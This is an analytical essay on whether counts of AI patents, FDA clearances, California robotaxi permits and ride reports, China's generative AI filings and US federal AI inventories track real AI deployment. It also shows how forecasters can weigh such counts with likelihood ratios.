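Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a classifier that reached a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. They give 40.5% and 37.5% for the US patent office's original classifier. The size of a count depends on both numbers:

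patents flagged = real AI patents × recall ÷ precision

For every 1,000 real AI patents, the new classifier would flag about 941 patents, 913 of them correctly. The old one would flag about 926, but only 375 of them correctly. Its total is still close to 1,000 because its false positives nearly offset the patents it misses. These errors do little harm to a chart of yearly totals, but they could invalidate a study of which companies or fields are ahead.

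The 97.0% probably overstates the classifier's performance on ordinary patents. Fang and colleagues tested it on a held-out fifth of the patent office's training examples. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, explain that the office drew the non-AI examples at random from patents far from AI so that the labels would be reliable. This also made them easy to distinguish from AI patents. When the office checked the labels by hand, only about 92% were correct. The low figures for the old classifier seem to come from a different test, on 368 documents that patent examiners had labeled, so the gap between the two classifiers is probably smaller than it looks.

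Precision also falls when AI patents are rarer than they were in the test. If half of the test patents were AI, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest. At the same error rates, its precision would be 78% in a collection where one patent in ten was AI.

Pairolero and colleagues ran a much harder test when they updated the patent office's classifier. They compared the old and new versions on 229 patent documents on which the two disagreed. The new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. The versions disagreed on 70% of the documents that at least one of them labeled as machine learning.

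The updated classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and users choose the score above which a patent counts as AI. Pairolero and colleagues report that the usual cutoff of 0.5 produces many more AI patents than the old version did, and that a higher cutoff brings the total back down. For users who want an accurate total, they recommend a cutoff at which precision equals recall, as the formula above implies.

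There is better evidence that the classifier by Fang and colleagues improves on the office's original one. Patents that only the new classifier flagged were closer in citations and vocabulary to the patents both had flagged than were those that only the original flagged. The same kind of check worked on Chinese patents, but the precision and recall figures come from American examples, so the error rates for Chinese patents are unknown.

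### How large China's lead is

China grants far more AI patents a year than the United States, but estimates of the gap vary by source. Tech Monitor's *AI patent activity*, which uses data from the vendor GlobalData, gives the most recent figures.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by each country's office, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |
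| *Owning the Intelligence* | Grants by applicant's country, 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
| Tech Monitor | Publications, June 2025 to May 2026 | 264,843 | 71,630 | 3.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by each country's office, 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Stanford HAI | Grants, 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |

(The text of the AI Index gives 15,290 for the United States, but its chart and its percentages fit 15,920.)

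The absolute counts differ even more than the ratios. Fang and colleagues found 183,302 AI patents in China alone in 2023, while Stanford HAI's growth rate implies about 121,000 for the whole world that year. In July 2026, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported that worldwide grants had only just passed 100,000, according to the patent-data firm IFI CLAIMS. A forecasting question about AI patents would have to name its database, because the resolution date could differ by years from one database to another.

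Most of China's lead in AI patents reflects how much it patents in general. In 2023 the Chinese office granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds as the American one, and 3.8 times as many AI patents. AI patents made up 20.5% of the total in China and 21.2% in the United States. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) gives the same overall ratio for applications in 2025, with 1.9 million from China and 489,766 from the United States across all technologies. Stanford HAI's ratio for AI patents is higher, at 6.2, so China may have some extra lead under a narrower definition of AI.

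### Whether the Chinese patents are worth less

One argument against taking patent counts at face value is that later patents cite American AI patents more than Chinese ones. Citations are a common but disputed sign of influence. Stanford HAI reports that US patents receive 51.9% of all citations to AI patents and Chinese patents 29.8%. About 19% of US patents are never cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

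Stanford HAI compares the American share of citations, 51.9%, with the American share of patents, 12.1%. This exaggerates the contrast because the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the 12.1% is for 2024 alone, and the American share was much higher in earlier years. Using the cumulative totals in *Owning the Intelligence*, which draws on an earlier edition of the same data, an American patent has on average about five times as many citations as a Chinese one, compared with nearly 11 times using the mismatched shares.

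The fivefold citation gap partly reflects differences in citation practices. Patents mostly cite others from the same country, and US applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier work they know about, which lengthens their citation lists. American patents have also had more time to collect citations, since China's patent total grew mostly in recent years.

American applicants also file abroad for a larger share of their inventions. In *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, Clancy explains why researchers use foreign filings to filter for valuable inventions. Applying in several markets is expensive, so an applicant who does it probably expects the invention to earn money in each. A Chinese company that sells only at home has less reason to pay for foreign applications, however good its invention is.

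Tech Monitor reports 0.41 grants per AI patent application in China and 0.79 in the United States. This ratio seems to compare the grants in a period with the applications in the same period. It isn't the share of applications that succeed, since South Korea's figure is above 1. The ratio will be low wherever applications are growing fast, so a low figure is weak evidence of poor quality.

The most serious criticism is that subsidies and official targets have led Chinese companies and universities to patent inventions of little value. Fang and colleagues tested this by estimating each patent's value from unusual movements in its owner's share price around the day of the grant. If companies patented mainly to collect subsidies, investors should take little notice. But in both countries, AI patents in every subfield were worth more than other patents, with some of the largest premiums in language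 processing. The average value was lower in China.

This result counts against the claim that Chinese AI patents are worthless, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, so AI patents could still show a premium if subsidies inflate both groups. Investors may also value the subsidy itself. And share prices exist only for listed companies, while universities and state-owned enterprises hold many of China's AI patents. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from Stanford's center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), therefore goes too far when it extends the stock-market premium to patents held by universities.

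For these owners, Fang and colleagues rely on citations instead. Chinese private firms cite patents from state-owned enterprises and research institutions (0.533) more than patents from other private firms (0.467). This suggests at least some of the state sector's patents are useful. But the two figures add up to 1, so they look like shares of citations. If the state sector holds more than 53.3% of the patents available to cite, private firms cite its patents less often than expected from that share.

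The two main sources seem to disagree about whether American or Chinese inventors rely more on the other country's patents. Stanford HAI says that US filings cite Chinese patents often and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American patents than American inventors do on Chinese ones. Stanford HAI describes unadjusted citations, while Fang and colleagues adjust for the number of patents available in each country and for how often inventors cite their own country's work. The adjusted measure is better for judging dependence, because unadjusted citation counts are heavily affected by how many patents each country has and how many citations each patent contains.

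China's lead in valuable AI patents is probably much smaller than its lead in volume, and it may not have one. Patent totals are also a poor guide to each country's best AI systems. They put China far ahead, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* credits the United States with 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China with 35. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its nearest rival in March 2026.

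### Whether patents predict products

Clancy reviews decades of economic research on whether patents track innovation in general and concludes that companies patent fewer than half of their inventions. Manufacturers say they patent about half of their new products and a third of their new processes. When researchers look for patents on inventions entered in innovation prize competitions, they usually find them for only 10% to 30% of the entries.

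Many patents also turn out to have little value. Owners of US patents must pay fees to keep them in force. In March 2024, these fees were $2,000 after four years, $3,760 after eight and $7,700 after twelve. Of the patents granted in 1994, owners abandoned 20% at the first deadline and almost 60% before the end of the term. Owners who abandon a patent presumably expect it to earn less than the fee.

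Patents have some connection to products. Firms with more patents launch more consumer goods, and semiconductor firms with more patents are more likely to offer better storage. Across 28 technologies, those with more patents improved faster. But these relationships are weak, and a 10% rise in patenting typically goes with much less than a 10% rise in other measures of innovation. In the US economy as a whole, patent applications reached new highs after 2000 while productivity growth fell to new lows.

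The link is stronger when researchers weight patents by their value, for instance with citations or share prices. Clancy thinks patents are a biased sample of inventions. Larger firms, for example, are more likely to patent. In one survey, 69% of firms with sales above $1 billion called patents important, compared with 24% of those with sales below $10 million. Clancy thinks careful studies can correct for much of the bias by comparing similar firms in the same industry and year, which a chart of raw national totals does not do.

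### Whether clearances are a better measure

In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026) argue that FDA clearances are a better record of AI innovation than patents. In their view, patents and job advertisements are "measures of intent or input", while a clearance shows that a firm has brought a regulated product to market. They linked clearances, US patents, scientific papers and company accounts for makers of radiology, cardiovascular and neurology devices.

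Their model first estimates how much a firm collaborates with outsiders on AI research, using the affiliations listed on its AI papers. It then estimates how that collaboration and the firm's AI patents affect the chance that it introduces an AI device, and finally how introducing one affects value added per employee and profit margins.

AI patents only weakly predicted whether a firm would introduce an AI device. A tenfold increase in a firm's AI patents two years earlier was associated with a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in its chance of introducing one, against an average chance of 4.8%. When small and large firms were analyzed separately, the rise was about 0.9 points for small firms and 1.2 points for large ones. One more outside partner per AI paper was associated with a rise of 3.1 points. These estimates control for a firm's size, total patenting and collaboration, so AI patents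 might predict devices somewhat better without those controls. The result still fits the general evidence that patents and products are only loosely connected.

The productivity findings are harder to accept. In one version of the model, each additional AI device is associated with about 5% more value added per employee, and in another with about 17%. In a third, raising a firm's probability of introducing an AI device from zero to one would make its workers five times as productive, which is implausible. Many firms appear in the data only once, so Shermatov and colleagues could not check whether a given firm became more productive after its first AI device. Firms that were already productive may be more likely to develop one. The effect on profit margins disappears when the researchers estimate the three steps together.

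The study also doesn't test clearances against patents. It counts a device as introduced once the FDA has cleared it, so it treats clearance and market entry as the same event. Some cleared products have hardly any recorded use in insurance claims. The model also assumes that AI patents affect productivity only by leading to AI devices. This assumption is doubtful for a conglomerate that uses AI in its factories, and it rules out the possibility that patents carry information that clearances lack.

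The argument is sound for the narrower purpose of learning which companies can get a medical AI product through regulation. Clearances are the better count for this because they are closer to a sale than patents are, they require a finished product, and the public list is more up to date than patent databases. But patent examiners require an invention to be new, while FDA reviewers mostly require a device to be equivalent to an older one. Clearances are therefore the better measure of commercialization, and patents, after filtering for value, are probably the better measure of novelty. Outside medicine and a few other regulated fields, there is no equivalent of a clearance.

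Nobody seems to have compared patents and clearances fairly. A fair comparison would take both counts for the same firms in one year and test which better predicts something neither measures directly, such as insurance claims or sales of AI products two years later.

### Secrecy, open publication and AI-drafted applications

Patents are a particularly poor guide to the most advanced AI because its developers can protect their methods by keeping them secret. A patent requires the owner to publish how the invention works. That is a reasonable trade for the maker of a physical product, because competitors can buy the product and take it apart anyway. But a method for training an AI model is used inside the developer's data center, so it is hard for rivals to copy, and a patent owner would struggle to prove that a rival had used it. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer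 disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Companies that keep such details secret are unlikely to describe all their best methods in patents.

Other developers give their methods away by publishing them, which costs almost nothing and prevents competitors from patenting them later. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024, nearly twice its count of AI patents. GitHub, where developers can share code without a patent, had 5.58 million AI projects in 2025.

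Patent counts can fall while a technology improves and spreads. According to Fang and colleagues, US patents in natural language processing peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then declined somewhat through 2023. In those same years, language models went from a research topic to products with hundreds of millions of users. A forecaster who relied on these counts in 2023 would have concluded that the field was past its peak. Some of the decline reflects a general fall in US patenting, and some reflects the delay before a patent is granted.

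AI can also raise the count by making applications cheaper to write. Suppose a company expects a patent to be worth $8,000, but drafting and filing the application costs $10,000, so it doesn't file. If an AI system does most of the drafting and the cost falls to $5,000, the company will file, even though the invention is no better. In this example, AI has become more capable at writing applications, which is unrelated to the technology that the patent describes.

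AI may already be inflating patent filings. Worldwide applications rose 6% in 2025, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, according to Xinhua, and India's rose 37.5%. But WIPO's figures don't show how many applicants used AI, and India's growth could have many other causes. Examiners should reject some of the weaker applications, so grants will probably inflate less than filings. A better test is whether owners pay to keep the resulting patents, but an application from 2025 may not become a patent until 2027 or later, and the first payment is due about four years after that.

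## Driverless-car permits, AI service registers and government inventories

An AI patent can exist without a product. California's driverless-car permits, China's register of generative AI services and the US government's inventory of its own AI uses are closer to actual use, because each entry represents a company or system that is operating or preparing to operate. Of the three governments, only California's also publishes how much people use the systems.

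### How California permits driverless cars

A company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicle to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

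The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 test miles at each stage with a light vehicle, or 500,000 with a heavy truck, before moving to the next permit. An entry therefore shows that a company has done some driving, but the required mileage is small compared with that of a commercial service.

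The DMV's list shows current permit holders, so companies that leave disappear from it. By contrast, an undated copy of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists 13 permits, including three labelled "suspended" that belong to Cruise, which stopped operating in late 2023. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, holds four of the 13, so counting rows would also overstate the number of companies.

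### Fewer permit holders, more rides

The number of companies with a permit to test autonomous vehicles in California has fallen by more than half since 2019. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) reported 65 in December 2019. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed 30 in March 2025, and the October 2026 list had 26 (California DMV, 2026).

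| Date | Permits to test with a safety driver | Permits to test without one | Paid driverless travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 65 | 1 | None |
| March 2025 | 30 | 6 | Between 0.5 and 5 million passenger miles a month |
| October–November 2026 | 26 | 6 | About 9 million passenger miles in September |

A passenger mile is one person traveling one mile. The 2025 range comes from Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, which reports less than half a million passenger miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million by September 2025. The 2026 figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying Waymo's 1,528,823 rides in September by an average trip of 4.25 miles and 1.4 passengers.

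The list has shrunk only slightly since March 2025, but nine companies left it, including Mobileye, Motional and Valeo, and five joined. Two others, Apollo and AutoX, seem only to have changed their names, since the areas approved for them in 2025 match those approved for AutoMo USA and Tensor Auto in 2026. One of the newcomers, Kodiak AI, makes self-driving trucks. InsideEVs reports that Kodiak and Aurora received the first permits for heavy trucks after the state lifted its ban on them, so Kodiak's entry is partly due to a change in the rules.

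Deployment permits rose from three to four in the same period, when Zoox joined Waymo, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz. The permits cover very different activities. Mercedes-Benz's is for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph. As of August 2026, Waymo provided every paid robotaxi ride in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, while Zoox was giving rides for free.

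The number of permit holders doesn't change when one company grows. Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, according to *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim), which studies the reports that operators must send to the CPUC. It completed 4.08 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which uses the same source. September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier.

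Waymo's territory has also grown under its existing authority. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California and its use of a new vehicle. The area covered by Waymo's reports then grew from five counties to 18. Hubbard treats this as a sign of intent, because Waymo plans a gradual rollout and the public reports don't show where rides took place.

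Test mileage can also fall while service grows. Companies with testing permits drove 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024, about half the previous year's total, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Paid service grew rapidly in the middle of that year. Part of the drop must come from Cruise's exit, and some probably comes from Waymo moving its driving from testing to deployment, where miles don't count as test miles. The total rose back above nine million the following year.

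Even direct records of use need some care, because a robotaxi fleet's total miles can grow quickly while the number of rides falls. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second, but rides fell by 3% and miles driven with a passenger rose by only about 5%. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that Waymo was positioning cars for its expansion, or that a pause in freeway service had left cars badly placed.

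### Why takeover reports were a poor measure of skill

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report "disengagements", which are occasions when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The number of test miles per disengagement looks like a score for driving skill.

*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, uses the 2025 figures this way. It gives about 60,000 miles per takeover for Zoox, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and fewer than 700 for Nuro. Nuro's figure is so much lower that it may reflect a real difference. But by the same measure, Zoox looks three times as good as Waymo, which was already providing about a million paid rides a month.

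Much of the problem is that a takeover depends on the human as well as the software. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and each company's car would have crashed once without help. The first tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so ten times. The second tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so twice. The second company's instructions are more dangerous, but it scores 5,000 miles per takeover while the first scores 1,000. A company could therefore improve its score by making its tests less safe.

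The companies also test in different places. One that drives the same quiet streets every day will have fewer takeovers than one that tries a new city or vehicle. The reports exclude simulations and tests in other states, and they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also leave out a company's most mature driving, because the agency doesn't require companies to report disengagements under deployment permits. Waymo's score therefore covered its test cars but not the cars that carried paying passengers.

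Those cars get human help far more often than once every 20,000 miles. Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. The two rates measure different events, since a remote worker may only answer a question from a stopped car, while a safety driver takes the wheel. But the remote rate matters more to the cost of running a service, and it did not improve between the second and third quarters.

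The DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific measures. The rules it adopted require reports of system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled, according to TTNews' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The proposal defined hard braking as a deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second that cuts the car's speed by 3 meters per second or more, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph. A sensor can detect this without human judgment. The proposal also required companies to report miles driven in deployment, which the old reports did not include.

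### What crashes per mile add

A crash rate is a better measure because it tracks an outcome people care about and covers cars in ordinary service. Waymo reported 291 collisions in California in the second quarter of 2026, over about 28 million miles, or roughly 10 per million miles. In the third quarter it reported 201, or 6.0 per million miles.

That fall is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean the software drives better. Cars that drive empty may spend more time on quiet roads, which would lower the rate per mile. Hubbard checked for this by counting collisions per ride, and that rate also fell, by about 29%. Waymo's return to freeways at the end of July may also have lowered the rate per mile, since cars generally have fewer collisions per mile on freeways than on city streets.

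A rate of 6.0 also can't be compared directly with the rate for human drivers. The CPUC's figure includes any contact, however minor, and people rarely report a scraped bumper. A fair comparison needs crashes recorded the same way for both, such as those that cause an injury or set off an airbag, on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo publishes such a comparison, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) describes the version with data through September 2025, which covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo calls the results strong and has an obvious interest in them, but the method is sound in principle.

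Even 127 million miles is too few to compare death rates. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers would average only one or two deaths over that distance. Injuries are common enough to compare over far fewer miles.

### What China's register reviews

China requires companies to file some generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This can include almost any public chatbot.

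The review mainly covers safety and content. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, providers must check the sources of their training data and test the model's answers for 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The provider must also show that the model refuses most questions it should refuse without refusing many harmless ones. These checks don't measure how well the model writes code or solves mathematics problems, so a weak model that behaves predictably can pass.

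The register has two parts, filings and registrations. A provider files a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model, for instance by sending users' questions to it through an API (a connection between two programs), registers the application with a local office instead. If one company files a chatbot and 20 others use its model to build tutoring apps, the register gains one filing and 20 registrations, all based on the same model.

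The latest totals come from a 20 November notice by 国家网信办 (the CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The August figures are from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the year's additions. Subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024.

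| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, filings grew by 66% and registrations by 120%. The two columns total 2,200 entries, but that doesn't mean there are 2,200 Chinese models.

The totals are cumulative. The CAC announced 133 new filings and 224 new registrations for September and October, which exactly match the increases since August. Either no service closed in those two months, which is hard to believe, or the CAC did not subtract the ones that did.

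A separate set of rules requires some companies to file their algorithms. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, this duty began in March 2022 for recommendation systems, such as those that choose short videos, and in January 2023 for software that generates text, voices or images. One product can therefore appear in more than one Chinese tally.

### How many of the listed services have many users

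Only 12 Chinese AI apps had more than 10 million monthly users in July 2026, down from 13 in June, according to *AI App月报*, a monthly survey in the Beijing News (杜 and 罗, 2026). The number had stayed at 12 or 13 since the companies' Spring Festival promotions. The CAC added 124 filed services in July and August alone.

Twelve apps are equivalent to about 1% of the services filed by the end of August. The true share of listed services with substantial use is probably higher, because many people use AI without opening a separate AI app. The research firm QuestMobile estimates that in September 2026, AI features inside other apps had 639 million monthly users and phone makers' AI applications had 783 million (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). Some filed services also sell mainly to businesses, whose use these surveys may miss. A lower threshold, such as one million users, would also raise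 the share.

Use is concentrated even among the leaders. QuestMobile estimates that standalone AI apps had 546 million monthly users in September, of whom 419 million used ByteDance's Doubao, 158 million used Alibaba's Qianwen and 123 million used DeepSeek. Rival firms' estimates can differ a lot. The Beijing News used data from Xsignal, which estimated that Doubao had 529 million users in July, 110 million more than QuestMobile's estimate for September. Doubao is unlikely to have lost that many users in two months.

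In 2025, the register grew at about the same rate as use. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year before, according to an official survey reported in ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026). National filings grew by 148% over the same 12 months. One match is weak evidence of a lasting relationship, because both series started from a low base and a handful of apps could have produced nearly all the growth in users without the hundreds of new filings.

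Local officials nevertheless cite the register as a sign of success. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city has over 200 registered models, 30% of the national total, and that its leading models have 1.439 billion registered users. That is more than the population of China, so many users must have several accounts or live abroad, and the number of active users would be a better measure of use.

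The register also omits many products. By July 2026, Chinese regulators had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products for breaking rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The register had fewer than 2,000 entries at the time. Some of the 14,000 products may not have been required to file, but the market still appears to be far larger than the register.

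### The US government's inventory of its own AI

An executive order of December 2020 requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. An entry might be a program that sorts benefit claims or one that finds wildfires in satellite images. The order exempts national security systems, AI research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Because of the last exemption, the inventories can omit some of the AI that federal employees use most.

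Government agencies compile their own AI inventories, so their staff decide whether a system counts as AI and whether two related tools are one use or two. Entries don't need approval from an outside reviewer, unlike the medical devices that the FDA clears. GAO, the congressional audit agency, checked the early inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies.

Many entries in government inventories are planned uses. Agencies reported roughly 1,200 current and planned uses of AI to GAO, but only about 200 were in operation, and more than 500 were still at the planning stage. Counting all 1,200 as current uses would have overstated actual use about sixfold.

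An inventory's total can rise while use falls. Suppose an agency lists 60 planned uses, 25 pilots and 15 systems in use. The next year it adds ten plans and retires five of the systems in use, which it drops from the list. The inventory grows from 100 entries to 105, while the number of systems in use falls from 15 to 10.

The combined inventory listed about 700 AI uses in 2023 and more than 1,700 when the government first published the 2024 version. Late submissions raised the 2024 total past 2,100. Agencies were adopting AI quickly in those years, but some of the increase may come from more thorough reporting, because the White House budget office had issued more detailed instructions for 2024.

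The instructions changed again in 2025. A single category of "high-impact" AI replaced the 2024 labels for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The 2024 instructions also separated the "implementation and assessment" stage from "operation and maintenance", while the 2025 instructions have "pilot" and "deployed" stages. A system that an agency was still assessing in 2024 could fall under either of the new stages. Comparing the number of systems in operation in the two years would therefore require matching individual entries, because the total could change even if agencies didn't switch anything on or off.

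Even an accurate "deployed" label doesn't show how much people use a system. A chatbot open to 50,000 employees and a model that one scientist runs twice a year each count as one entry.

### When a register shows deployment

A register becomes informative about deployment when it records amounts of use and removes dead entries. The tallies meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Tally | Removes dead entries | Records amounts of use |
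|---|---|---|
| California DMV permits | Yes | Test miles, with deployment miles added under the 2026 rules |
| CPUC reports on paid driverless service | Yes, in effect, since a closed service has no trips to report | Trips, passengers and miles |
| China's generative AI register | Apparently not | No |
| US federal AI inventory | Partly, through a "retired" label | No, only the stage of each project |

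The FDA's list of AI devices, which records no use and rarely loses an entry, resembles the Chinese register most closely.

Recording use matters more than removing closed services. Suppose 90 of the 100 services on a register have closed and the other ten have a million users each. If the register records users, the total is ten million even if the closed services stay listed, because they add zero. Removing the closed services without recording users shows only that ten are still operating, which would be equally true if each had five users. The DMV keeps its permit list up to date, but the list still shrank while driverless travel multiplied.

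Removing dead entries helps most when a register has no figures on use. The count then shows how many suppliers remain, and a fall can reveal that companies are giving up or merging. In China, researchers could partly measure the use of filed models without a new survey. The notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) requires live applications to display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use. Researchers could match these numbers to estimates of each app's audience to work out how many filed models have real demand.

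Even good records of use can have gaps. Tesla sells rides in California under the kind of permit limousine companies hold, so it doesn't have to send the CPUC the quarterly reports required of Waymo. (Road to Autonomy also says Tesla has no DMV testing permit, but this is probably a mistake, because Tesla is on the DMV's lists for March 2025 and October 2026.) Leaving Tesla out is correct for a count of driverless rides, since the state doesn't consider its service autonomous. But the CPUC's total is too low for a forecaster who wants to know how many miles Californians travel with software doing most of the driving.

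## How to use these counts in a forecast

When a count rises, a forecaster has to judge how much of the rise comes from AI that works better or reaches more people. It helps to split the count into factors, check which could have changed, and then work out how much the rise should change a probability.

### A model of the count

We can write the number of new entries in a year as a product of five factors:

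count = systems built × share needing a filing × share filed × share approved × share detected

For the FDA's list, "systems built" means AI products that are ready for American patients or clinics. The share needing a filing depends on the law, which exempts products such as some decision-support software. Some companies that need authorization never apply, perhaps because they run out of money first, so the share filed is below 100%. The share approved is the fraction of applications that end in authorization. The share detected is the fraction of authorized AI devices that the FDA finds and lists, and it can change whenever the FDA changes its search.

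All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Starting year | More entries, same number of systems | Twice the systems, same number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share needing a filing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Share filed | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Share approved | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Share detected | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| New entries | 180 | 321 | 180 |

If companies file more often, the agency approves more applications and its search improves, the count rises by 78% even though the number of systems hasn't changed. The count stays the same if developers build twice as many systems but a new rule halves the share that need a filing.

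Use has a formula of its own:

use = systems built × share adopted × uses per adopted system

The number of systems built is the only factor in both formulas, so the count and use grow at the same rate only if the other factors stay constant or their changes cancel out. Capability isn't in either formula, because an excellent system and a mediocre one each add one entry. Better AI can raise the count by making more products worth building, but a forecaster can infer capability from the count only if that link is also stable.

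Small changes in the shares can make the count misleading. If each of the four shares in the count typically moves up or down by about 10% a year, independently of the others, their product typically moves by about 20%. The count could then easily rise 20% in a year when developers built no more systems than before.

### How far a count should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

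new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a forecaster wants to know whether the use of medical AI has doubled in three years, and starts at even odds (50%). The forecaster estimates that yearly clearances would double with probability 0.6 if use has doubled and 0.5 if it has not, then learns that clearances did double. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1.2:1, which is a probability of about 55%.

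The forecaster wants the probability that use has doubled given that clearances double. The 0.6 is the probability that clearances double given that use has doubled, so answering 60% would be a mistake.

Now suppose the forecaster looks at paid insurance claims, which would double with probability 0.8 if use has doubled and with probability 0.2 if it has not.

| Invented indicator | Likelihood ratio if it doubles | Forecast if it doubles | Forecast if it doesn't |
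|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| Paid claims | 4 | 80% | 20% |

One doubling of paid claims provides as much evidence as nearly eight independent observations as weak as the clearances. Eight years of clearance data would not be enough to match it, because the years aren't independent. For instance, a cheaper route to market raises the count in every later year.

The probabilities are invented, but the two figures for clearances would realistically be close together. On the FDA's current list, yearly authorizations grew by a factor of at least 1.8 over every three-year interval from 2016 to 2025. Because the count has roughly doubled every three years under very different conditions, another doubling would provide little information.

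A forecaster can strengthen a weak indicator by ruling out other explanations. If the rules and the FDA's search haven't changed, and the new entries aren't mostly updates of old products, clearances would be less likely to double without a rise in use. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the likelihood ratio to 2 and the forecast to 67%.

### How counts inflate

A count inflates when people start filing things they once would not have bothered to file. This can happen because filing has become cheaper or someone rewards it. The extra entries tend to be worth less than the earlier ones, so the total grows faster than use.

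Both causes affect music streaming, where AI has made songs very cheap to produce and services pay royalties for streams. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the streaming company Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer believes fraud is the main reason people upload them. Across Deezer's whole catalog, 8% of streams are fraudulent, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

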